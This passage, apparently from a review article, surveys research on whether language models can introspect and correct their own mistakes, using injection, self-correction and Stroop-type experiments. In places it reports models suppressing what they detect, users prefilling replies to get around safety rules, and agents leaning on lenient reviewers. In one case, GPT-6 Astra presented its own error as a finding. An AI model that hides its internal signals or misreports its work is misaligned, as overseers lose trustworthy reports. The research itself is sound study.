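Training may also teach models not to report what they detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the answer Qwen would have given at each layer. On trials with an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to almost 100 per cent near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar suppression in larger models on trials where the final answer was "no".

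Several changes brought more of this out:

- **Removing refusals:** Macar and colleagues deleted the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, on the theory that the same training had taught it to deny having inner states. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.
- **Adding a trained vector:** They also trained a single fixed vector, added to every run of the model, to encourage correct reports. On concepts it had not met in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms.
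- **Explaining the mechanism:** Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a document about how a model might access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0.2 to only 0.8 per cent.

False alarms stayed low, so these changes did more than make the models more likely to say "yes". Macar and colleagues think the trained vector mostly made Gemma more assertive in reporting signals it already had.

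The effect of a prompt is hard to predict, however. The document that helped Qwen cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. With a vaguer question, Qwen did best after reading meaningless filler text. Rubin and colleagues report that, in August 2026, Ferrara found that probes could recover information about an intervention even when the models' own reports were unreliable. A user who gets a "no" from a chatbot can't tell whether it detected nothing or detected something and failed to report it.

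### Training models to introspect

If models have information that they don't report, training might help them report it. Macar and colleagues describe a study in which Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections. For concepts that had not appeared in training, the best result was 95.5 per cent detection and 71.2 per cent correct naming, with no false alarms. The training also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

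In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences had received an injection. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, improved from about chance (9.6 per cent) to 60.6 per cent accuracy, averaged across layers and injection strengths. The two larger models improved less, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent.

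Hahami and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to a task the models had not practised, judging which of two injections was stronger. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, which they present as transfer, although guessing would score 50 per cent. At its best combination of layer and strength, the model's score rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent, so some of the skill transferred under favourable conditions. The larger models had already scored 100 per cent at their best settings, and their averages hardly changed. As with the self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar trained, the gains were largest on the task the models had practised.

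A model can also learn to give accurate reports without using the state it is reporting, which researchers call causal bypassing. Suppose a unit in a model is usually active when the model reads sad text. If the model is rewarded for correctly reporting the unit's activity, it could learn to base its reports on how sad the text is. The reports would nearly always be right, but they would fail if someone changed the unit's activity without changing the text.

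Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that models given ordinary training reported internal signals well when the signals varied naturally, but poorly when the researchers altered them directly. Adding such alterations to the training fixed most of the problem without making the reports on natural variation worse.

Developers who train a chatbot to report on itself could easily make the same mistake. If they rewarded it for reporting its own flattery, it might learn which conversations usually contain flattery and report it in those. The reports could still be useful to Tom, but they would be based on the kind of conversation he was having, and another program could produce them just as well.

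### Disowning words the model did not choose

In most of these experiments, researchers ask a model about a state they have planted in it. Lindsey's prefill experiment is closer to self-correction because the question is about the model's own reply.

In one experiment, a researcher showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Before it could answer, he filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

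A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To find out whether the model also used its earlier processing, Lindsey repeated the test and injected the vector for bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. This made Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting the vector for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting the vector for bread after the reply.

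The timing matters because the visible text was identical in every version, so the model must have been comparing the word in its reply with some record of what it had been about to say. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many of the other models showed it to some extent. It was strongest when Lindsey injected at a layer just past the middle of the model. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not produce the effect, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

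Lindsey thinks models may have developed this check because it is useful. People often write part of a model's response themselves to get around its safety rules, and developers train models to resist this. If Lindsey is right, models also monitor their outputs in this way outside experiments, at least when someone asks about the out-of-place word.

Lederman and Mahowald replaced a model's reply of "Ok" with an out-of-place word such as "Bread" before asking about injected thoughts. When no concept had been injected, neither Qwen nor Llama took the stray word as evidence of an injection. When the researchers injected the concept matching the word, the word helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them notice it.

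The prefill check tests whether an output matches what the model had been about to write, so it can't catch a harmful output that the model was already disposed to produce. The chatbot was disposed to call Tom's plan brave, for example, so the check would not flag that word.

### From injected thoughts to ordinary conversations

Models never encounter concept injection in training or in normal use, so whatever they use to detect it must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey suggests it may be a general mechanism for detecting activations that are unusual for the context. That would fit most of the evidence, including the "apple" guesses and the confusion between injections and misleading prompts.

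But a mechanism like this, which reacts to departures from normal, would be bad at catching flattery and reassurance, the faults that matter most in a chatbot used for support. A model trained on people's approval may produce them all the time, and warm replies become more predictable as a conversation fills with them. If anything, the mechanism would be more likely to react when the chatbot stopped praising Tom's café and asked what he would live on.

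The size of the disturbance matters too. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the injection behind Hahami's 88 per cent result was about twice as large as a typical activation in that model. The slow shift in tone over a long conversation may change the activations much less. Most of the successful models also had a prompt telling them what to look for, which a worried user is unlikely to supply.

Lindsey proposes extending the method from single words to preferences and tendencies. For example, a researcher could inject a tendency to flatter while a model answers a user, then check whether the model notices the tendency and whether its next reply is more candid.

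## Experiments on finding and fixing errors

Noticing a fault in its reply helps the user only if the model then writes a better one. Researchers can measure this by giving a model problems with known answers, asking it to review its answers, and counting how many improve and how many get worse. The model can look for errors by rereading what it wrote, so these experiments don't depend on introspection.

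### Revision with and without outside help

Intrinsic self-correction is revision in which the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was wrong. In other experiments, the model gets help from a failed software test, a search engine, a person or another model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, treat intrinsic self-correction as the more direct test of a model's own abilities.

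Researchers can give a model outside help without noticing. If they ask it to try again only after a wrong answer, the request reveals that the answer was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the model can then correct itself just by switching its answer. Tom can't give a chatbot that hint when he asks it to check the budget for his board-game café, because he doesn't know where the mistakes are.

Outside information can make a large difference to how well models revise their answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of prompting a model to revise. In one of them, Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on its attempt and then tries again. Averaged over several models, accuracy on the question set HotpotQA rose from 80.8 to 88.0 per cent when Reflexion could use external tools, but fell to 69.5 per cent when it could not. On simple maths problems,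 accuracy rose from 86.5 to 89.9 per cent with tools and fell to 67.6 per cent without them.

Reflexion was designed to use tools, so the version without them is weak evidence about intrinsic self-correction in general. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own draft, raised accuracy on the same maths problems to 92.2 per cent with no outside help. CRITIC, which did use outside help, lowered accuracy to 77.5 per cent. Still, Tie and colleagues found that methods with external help were generally more stable and gained more on average.

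### The arithmetic of a second look

A second look can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, b the share of right answers it spoils, and f the share of wrong answers it fixes. Then:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then revises its answers and changes 5 per cent of the right ones to wrong ones. It loses four right answers. If it also fixes 15 per cent of its 20 wrong answers, it gains three, and its accuracy falls to 79 per cent. If it fixes 30 per cent, it gains six, and its accuracy rises to 82 per cent.

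The second look raises accuracy only if f is greater than ab / (1 − a), which is 20 per cent in this example. This threshold rises steeply with the model's initial accuracy. A model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers has to fix 5 per cent of its mistakes to keep its accuracy from falling, while one that starts at 95 per cent and spoils the same share has to fix 95 per cent. A strong model that reconsiders everything therefore needs to spoil very few of its right answers. It could avoid much of the risk by reconsidering only the answers it doubts, provided its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

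### Early gains and the doubts about them

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had a single model write a draft, then comment on it and rewrite it several times. Across seven tasks, the results improved by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the improvement came on tasks such as writing a better reply in a dialogue. On maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The comments were part of the problem, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths answers was that everything looked good.

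Huang and colleagues soon reported worse results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to find problems in their own answers, without telling them which answers were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round of review and to 89 per cent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent.

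Self-correction appeared to work when the researchers used the answer key to stop a model from revising answers that were already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Using the answer key this way makes b zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall. Some earlier studies had reported gains under this condition.

Huang and colleagues also retested a task from Self-Refine in which a model had to write a passage using every word on a list. In the original experiment, the feedback prompt clearly asked for every word, but the first prompt did not. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model did better in one attempt than it had with self-refinement, and a round of self-correction then made the result worse. The gain in the original experiment had come largely from the clearer instruction in the feedback prompt.

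In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues attributed much of the conflict in this research to differences in method. Some studies had used answer keys that no user would have, and others had started with weak prompts, which made it easy to improve on the first attempt. Setting these aside, they found no good evidence that prompting alone made models correct themselves, except on tasks where checking an answer is unusually easy. Revision did work when models had reliable outside feedback or extensive training in self-correction.

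### Errors in a user's text and in the model's own

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know enough to recognise it. But models also miss mistakes that they can recognise elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui put the same error in two places. In one version it was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the opening of the model's own reply, which Tsui had written as a prefill for the model to continue.

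If a user writes "7 × 8 = 54" and asks for the total, a model is likely to point out that the product is 56. But if the same line is already in the model's own reply, it is more likely to build the rest of the calculation on 54. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. The blind spot rate compares a model's success in the two cases, and is zero if the model does equally well in both. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average rate was 64.5 per cent.

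Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed but, in most cases, did not use it without this prompt. Tsui suggests that the training data is the cause, because the example replies people write for models rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, exposes the model to many of its own failed attempts, and models trained this way had little or no blind spot.

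One weakness of the experiment is that the models did not make these errors themselves. A prefilled mistake may be one that the model would never make, and the previous section described evidence that models can sometimes detect words in their replies that they did not write. A model's own errors could be harder for it to catch, since whatever caused an error may also affect the model's check.

If the blind spot extends to advice, a chatbot could notice that rent is missing from a budget Tom's brother wrote but overlook the same omission in one it wrote itself. Tom might then get a better check by pasting the chatbot's budget into a new conversation as someone else's work. This is a guess, because Tsui tested short problems with definite answers.

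### Training models to revise

If models rarely see corrections in training, developers could show them more. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first trained a model to imitate examples in which it had corrected a wrong answer, but this didn't work well. The model tended either to leave its first answer almost unchanged or to learn to fix the mistakes in those examples, which were no longer the mistakes it made.

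Their solution, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own current mistakes. In the first stage, the developers reward the model for a correct second attempt while keeping its first attempts close to what it would have written before. Without that restriction, the model could put all its effort into the first attempt and then repeat it. In the second stage they train both attempts, with a bonus for improvement:

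reward for the second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α sets the size of the bonus. The reward is 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0 per cent to 64.4 per cent between attempts. The share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from about 30 per cent to about 2 per cent, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. Most of the gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

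When the model is in use, this is intrinsic self-correction, because nobody tells the model whether its first answer was right. But training it required problems with an answer key. There is no answer key for whether a chatbot's encouragement was good for Tom, so developers who wanted to train that kind of revision would need another way to score it.

### Whether backtracking changes the answer

Reasoning models can revise their work before the user sees anything. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it rewarded mainly for correct final answers during training. As training went on, the model wrote longer traces and began to stop, question a step and try another approach, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Its accuracy on an American maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

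R1-Zero's backtracking and accuracy both increased during training, but that does not show that one caused the other. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote backtracking phrases before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when its reasoning trace contained them. A model could have learned to write "wait" from human text without learning to revise its answers.

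Researchers can test whether the backtracking affects the answer by cutting the trace short. Suppose a trace contains "17 × 24 = 398. Wait, let me check that. It's 408", and the model answers 408. A researcher can delete everything from "Wait" onwards and ask for the answer immediately. If the model now answers 398, the correction depended on the check, but if it still answers 408, it could have reached the right answer without it. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and also inserted mistakes into traces to see whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks.

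Researchers can also compare the first complete answer in an unedited trace with the last. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. The models often kept checking an answer after they had reached it, but the checks rarely changed it. Training models on traces with more of this reflection mainly improved their first answers and had less effect on their ability to correct wrong ones. Stopping the models earlier shortened their output by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points.

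These results count only what happens after the model has reached a complete answer, so they miss cases where it corrects itself by abandoning a bad approach halfway through. A check can also be useful even if it usually confirms the answer. But a long passage of apparent self-questioning is weak evidence that the model was open to changing its answer.

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues altered individual steps in a model's reasoning trace and measured how much each change affected the model's confidence in its final answer. Many steps had very little effect, including some in which the model appeared to be checking its work, and the researchers call these steps decorative. A trace can evidently include steps that did not influence the answer, as well as omit things that did.

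### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav and colleagues tested five models on seven sets of tasks to find where intrinsic self-correction helps. One set consisted of logic problems called SAT, in which the model receives a list of conditions, such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C", and has to decide which letters are true so that every condition holds. Here, making A and C true and B false works. Finding a solution to a long list can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions in turn.

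The other sets included difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH), questions from an expert-level test (Humanity's Last Exam), and three word games. On the logic problems and word games, the researchers asked each model to revisit the question and its previous answer, then revise. On BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, they had it write a critique before revising. The table gives five of the results, with b and f calculated from the numbers of answers that changed.

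| Model and task in Stav and colleagues | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |

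Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on the logic problems, but it did so for more than a third of them on the multiple-choice puzzles. A model that can check its solution against each condition has a reason to keep a correct one, but without such a check, its second answer may be no better than its first. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku abandoned 77 per cent of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose. The increase was not statistically significant, and some of the original right answers may have been lucky guesses.

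The three results for BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam in the table were too small to rule out chance. When Stav and colleagues pooled the results from the five models, however, accuracy or game scores rose significantly on every set of tasks. They also had two other models rate each type of BBEH puzzle for how much reasoning it required and how easily someone could verify an answer. Both ratings correlated with the gain from self-correction, at 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking. Puzzles rated low on both, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss.

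In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on a board and away from others. The player has no clear way to check whether a clue is good. When given a chance to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue about 99 per cent of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. Haiku seems to have treated the invitation to reconsider as an instruction to change something.

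The researchers didn't compare self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as solving each problem several times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. Even so, the study updates the pessimistic results from 2023. Current models can improve their answers without outside feedback, most reliably where they can verify them.

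The size of an improvement also depends on how well a model did at first. In the tests by Tie and colleagues, the method from Self-Refine raised average accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A starting score below that suggests something was wrong with the first prompt or with how the researchers read the answers, which is the problem Kamoi and colleagues had described. On simple maths problems, asking a model to reason step by step did almost as well as the best correction methods, with much less computation. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned some checking habits during training, gained little from further correction on most tasks.

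Small models may be unable to explain their own mistakes. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning together with the right answer. Each model then wrote a hint meant to help it solve the problem without giving the answer away, and tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains and often contained repetition or irrelevant statements.

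Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the right answer is unlikely to succeed without it. That probably goes too far, because writing a useful hint is a form of teaching, and a model might be able to fix a mistake it can't explain. The researchers also limited the models to 2,048 tokens, which is short for models trained to write long traces. But the models picked their words with some randomness, so a second attempt without a hint might have fixed some answers too, and the hints may have helped even less than the average suggests.

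### Improving a reply without finding a fault

Models can often improve harmful or biased replies when asked, even though such replies usually have no answer key. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a model general instructions to avoid toxic language or stereotypes, without pointing out anything wrong with its previous reply. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best score in the first round.

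The researchers also examined the model's activations with a simple classifier trained to recognise toxic text. The instructions moved the activations away from the direction that represented toxicity. In the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the researchers inserted an instruction to be offensive, and the activations moved sharply back towards toxicity, whatever the earlier rounds had contained.

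This suggests that the model was following the latest instruction and may never have identified what was wrong with its earlier reply. The improvement is real either way, and a chatbot that became less flattering on request would be useful to Tom. But if the improvement depends on the instruction, someone has to know to give it. Most of the analysis used a single small model, Zephyr-7B, and larger models may rely more on assessing their own text.

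### Long pieces of work

Most of these experiments involve a single short answer. In longer work, a model has to decide when to check, what to change and when to stop. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a test in which the startup TryAI let four models draw with simulated pencils and inspect their canvas at any time. In all eight runs that TryAI scored against the original painting, the final drawing was worse than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, and its best version came at about the fifth review.

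If scores go up and down at random, the best of 22 will usually be better than the last, so some of this decline would occur even if the reviews did no harm. The models also had no access to their scores. Still, the reviews didn't produce steady improvement, and the models neither stopped at their best version nor went back to it.

Research agents can find faults in their work and still fail to fix them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton-led team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an additional run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the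 other 1.

The agents had reviewed their own drafts many times, partly with separate review tools, and these reviews had raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. An agent's own review never recommended accepting the paper in dozens of rounds. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, although they finished with more than half of the budget unspent. R&D World reports that when the review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

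In Nelson and Narens's terms, the agents monitored their work fairly well but controlled it poorly. Adding a caveat is a limited form of revision, since it makes a paper more accurate without improving the research. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But their complaints matched problems the agents' own reviews had already identified.

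Agents do better when they can test a claim by running something. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a study in which 936 research agents worked for 12 weeks and exchanged critiques in chat rooms. The agents routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public. One announced an important correction to its headline result and said it should not wait until the end to share it. This is unusually good evidence of models correcting themselves without a person asking them to, although the report doesn't separate the mistakes that agents found alone from those that other agents pointed out.

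The checks were much weaker when they relied only on a paper's text. Agents then overlooked errors in the experiments' code and often overstated results that showed no effect. Running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed from the text alone. Times Higher Education also reports that the agents' papers were more rigorous than recent human ones and their claims better matched the evidence, but they introduced far fewer new ideas.

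A model is likely to overrate work that it can't inspect properly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects. Compared with human judges, an AI judge scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was flawed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents are bad at using. Although its scores were too high to show whether work was good enough, the AI judge did rank the systems in the right order.

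The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, judging them by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those requiring judgement.

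One of the mistakes shows how a model can notice something odd and draw the wrong conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed these failures but presented them as an important finding about what the other models could do, when they were evidence of its own error.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82 per cent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to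 rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This differs from the blind spot that Tsui measured, where models missed errors in their own text but recognised them in someone else's. A model that considers its own version better has no reason to revise it, and showing it a good example may not help. If told to keep working until it was satisfied, such a model could stop too early.

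## Psychological tests of executive function

The research agents described above found many faults in their own papers but rarely changed course because of them. Psychologists use tests of executive function to study the ability to act against a habit or an old plan. Several teams have given these tests to language models, and one of them, the Stroop task, provides the main experimental support for the claim that models lack executive control.

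### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a person sees colour words printed in coloured ink and has to name the colour of the ink. If the word BLUE appears in red ink, the right answer is "red". Practised readers can't help reading the word, so "blue" comes to mind first and they have to hold it back. When BLUE appears in blue ink, reading the word and naming the colour give the same answer. Psychologists compare speed or accuracy on conflicting and matching words to measure how much the habit of reading interferes.

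Language models have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours, so they should face a similar conflict. A chatbot that habitually encourages people would have to hold back that habit to ask Tom what he would live on if his café failed.

### Long lists of colour words

Patel, Wang and Fan showed models images of one to 40 words and asked them to read the words or name their colours. In some lists every word matched its colour, in others every word conflicted with it, and some lists were mixed. The researchers used neutral words and strings of the letter X for comparison.

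Press accounts give different impressions of which models the researchers tested. The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Patel, Wang and Fan (2025, *Supplementary Materials*) posted a summary of the results in January 2025. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* reports that they tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro later, in September. The journal's press release, EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, says that the newer models gave similar results, but it includes detailed figures only for the two older ones.

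Digital Today's *ChatGPT, Claude stumble in attention test, raising questions for AGI* reports that when every word conflicted with its colour, GPT-4o's accuracy was 91 per cent on lists of five words, 57 per cent on ten, 22 per cent on 20 and 15 per cent on 40. Claude's accuracy stayed at about 76 per cent up to 20 words, then fell to 24 per cent at 40. On mixed lists, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan's (2026) *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* gives accuracy on the 40-word conflicting lists as 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude, but these figures probably come from the mixed lists.

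The words seem to cause the errors, because the models named the colours of strings of X's almost perfectly. Those strings have colours but no meaning, so the result is evidence against the possibility that the models misjudged the colours or lost their place in the list. Their excellent scores on matching words don't rule this out, because a model can get those right by reading the words.

In a separate trial, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten conflicting words with no instructions. Claude identified it as a Stroop task but still got three of the ten colours wrong, so recognising that a situation calls for restraint evidently isn't enough to ensure it.

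The poor results on mixed lists may have a human parallel. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* describes how psychologists vary the share of matching words. People have little need to control their reading when most words match, but they prepare to ignore the words when most conflict. On a mixed list, reading the word sometimes gives the right answer, which may make it harder for a model to keep following the instruction.

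### Whether attention can suppress a habit

Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints the paper's conclusion that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts and fails to increase control as interference rises. Patel told Dolan that a goal in the human brain can inhibit a habitual response, whereas a transformer can only give that response less weight.

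The formula for attention weights, given earlier, supports part of this, because its exponentials can make a weight very small but never zero. Suppose only two signals compete, the colour and the word, and the colour's score is higher by g. Then:

weight on the colour = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 2, the colour gets 88 per cent of the weight, and the word's 12 per cent could still cause mistakes. If g is 10, the word gets less than 0.005 per cent. A soft constraint can therefore work as well as a hard one if the gap is large enough, and training can change the gap. Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but he would count that as a task-specific skill, and he doubts that general control will emerge without a dedicated mechanism.

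Wang and colleagues think that vision language models can already resolve conflict, to some extent, without a built-in control mechanism. Older computer simulations of the Stroop task included hand-built units that strengthened colour naming when the task required it. Vision language models have no such units, yet the larger ones in the study did almost as well on conflicting items as on matching ones in the standard tasks. Wang and colleagues say that more computation resolves conflict, but they compared bigger models with smaller ones and did not let any one model run for longer.

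The larger models still had trouble with harder "squared" tasks, which add a second conflict. In squared Stroop, a model sees a coloured word and has to pick the answer that names that colour, ignoring the colours of the answers themselves. Across the squared tasks, average accuracy was 63 per cent when everything matched and 30 per cent when there was a conflict. *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, gave 108 models 2,220 trials of this kind. GPT-4o handled the standard conflicts but not the squared ones.

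Both studies compare these results to those of people who have to answer very quickly. With almost no time, people guess. With slightly more, they take in the misleading word but can't yet suppress it, so they do worse than guessing on conflicting items. With enough time, they recover. On the squared tasks, small models guessed and larger ones did worse than guessing on conflicting items, but even the largest did not fully recover. The resemblance suggests that the larger models were processing the conflict. But size is a loose stand-in for time, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training, whereas the same person can be tested at different speeds.

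In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) tested whether control increases after a conflict. People tend to do better on a conflicting word if the word before it also conflicted, an effect called conflict adaptation. Hu showed 13 models pairs of colour words and found the same pattern in 12 of them. The other model already got every answer right.

In one small model, Hu then found a group of features that were more active after a conflict. Switching them off raised the error rate on a conflicting second word from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent when the first word had matched, and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent when the first word had conflicted. Errors on matching words hardly changed. These features therefore seem to help the model deal with conflict, although nobody designed them to.

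This is evidence against a general inability to increase control, but it comes from lists of two words, and Patel's models also did fairly well on short lists. Hu also acknowledges that a conflicting first word may make the task clearer rather than increase control, because reading and colour naming then give different answers.

### Memory and flexibility

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on working memory, flexibility and inhibition. The table gives the range of the models' scores and approximate scores for people.

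| Test in de Langis and colleagues | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one two steps back | 68–89% | 91% |
| Respond to the middle letter when its neighbours conflict | 40–60% | 93–96% |
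| Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning | 12–32% | 77% |

The models beat people on most of the memory tests, but they had an advantage because the digits stay in a model's context, while a person has to remember them. Even so, the models were less accurate when they had to reverse the digits.

Of these tests, card sorting is the most like a therapist changing course. The player sorts each card by number, colour or shape and is told only whether the choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards the rule changes, and the player has to work out the new one from the feedback. The models did no better than picking one of the three rules at random, which would score about 33 per cent. When the researchers gave the models an explicit strategy, the best score rose to 52 per cent.

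It isn't clear why the models failed. In an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), models kept using the old rule on 31 to 50 per cent of cards, which would be a failure of flexibility. In the 2026 version, models did so on only 2 to 9 per cent of cards, and most of their errors were of other kinds. Those models had hardly learned any rule, so they rarely had an old one to keep using.

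On the middle-letter test, known as the flanker task, letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on conflicting items from 47 to 91 per cent for a Llama model and from 64 to 98.5 per cent for a larger Qwen model. They wrote hundreds or even thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves in half a second. On card sorting, the reasoning version of Llama did no better than the ordinary one, and a small Qwen reasoning model scored between 22 and 53 per cent, depending on the prompt. Some reasoning traces had not finished after 30,000 tokens. In one, the model wrote that its last answer had been correct but then questioned whether the rule had changed anyway, which did not help because it came at the wrong moment.

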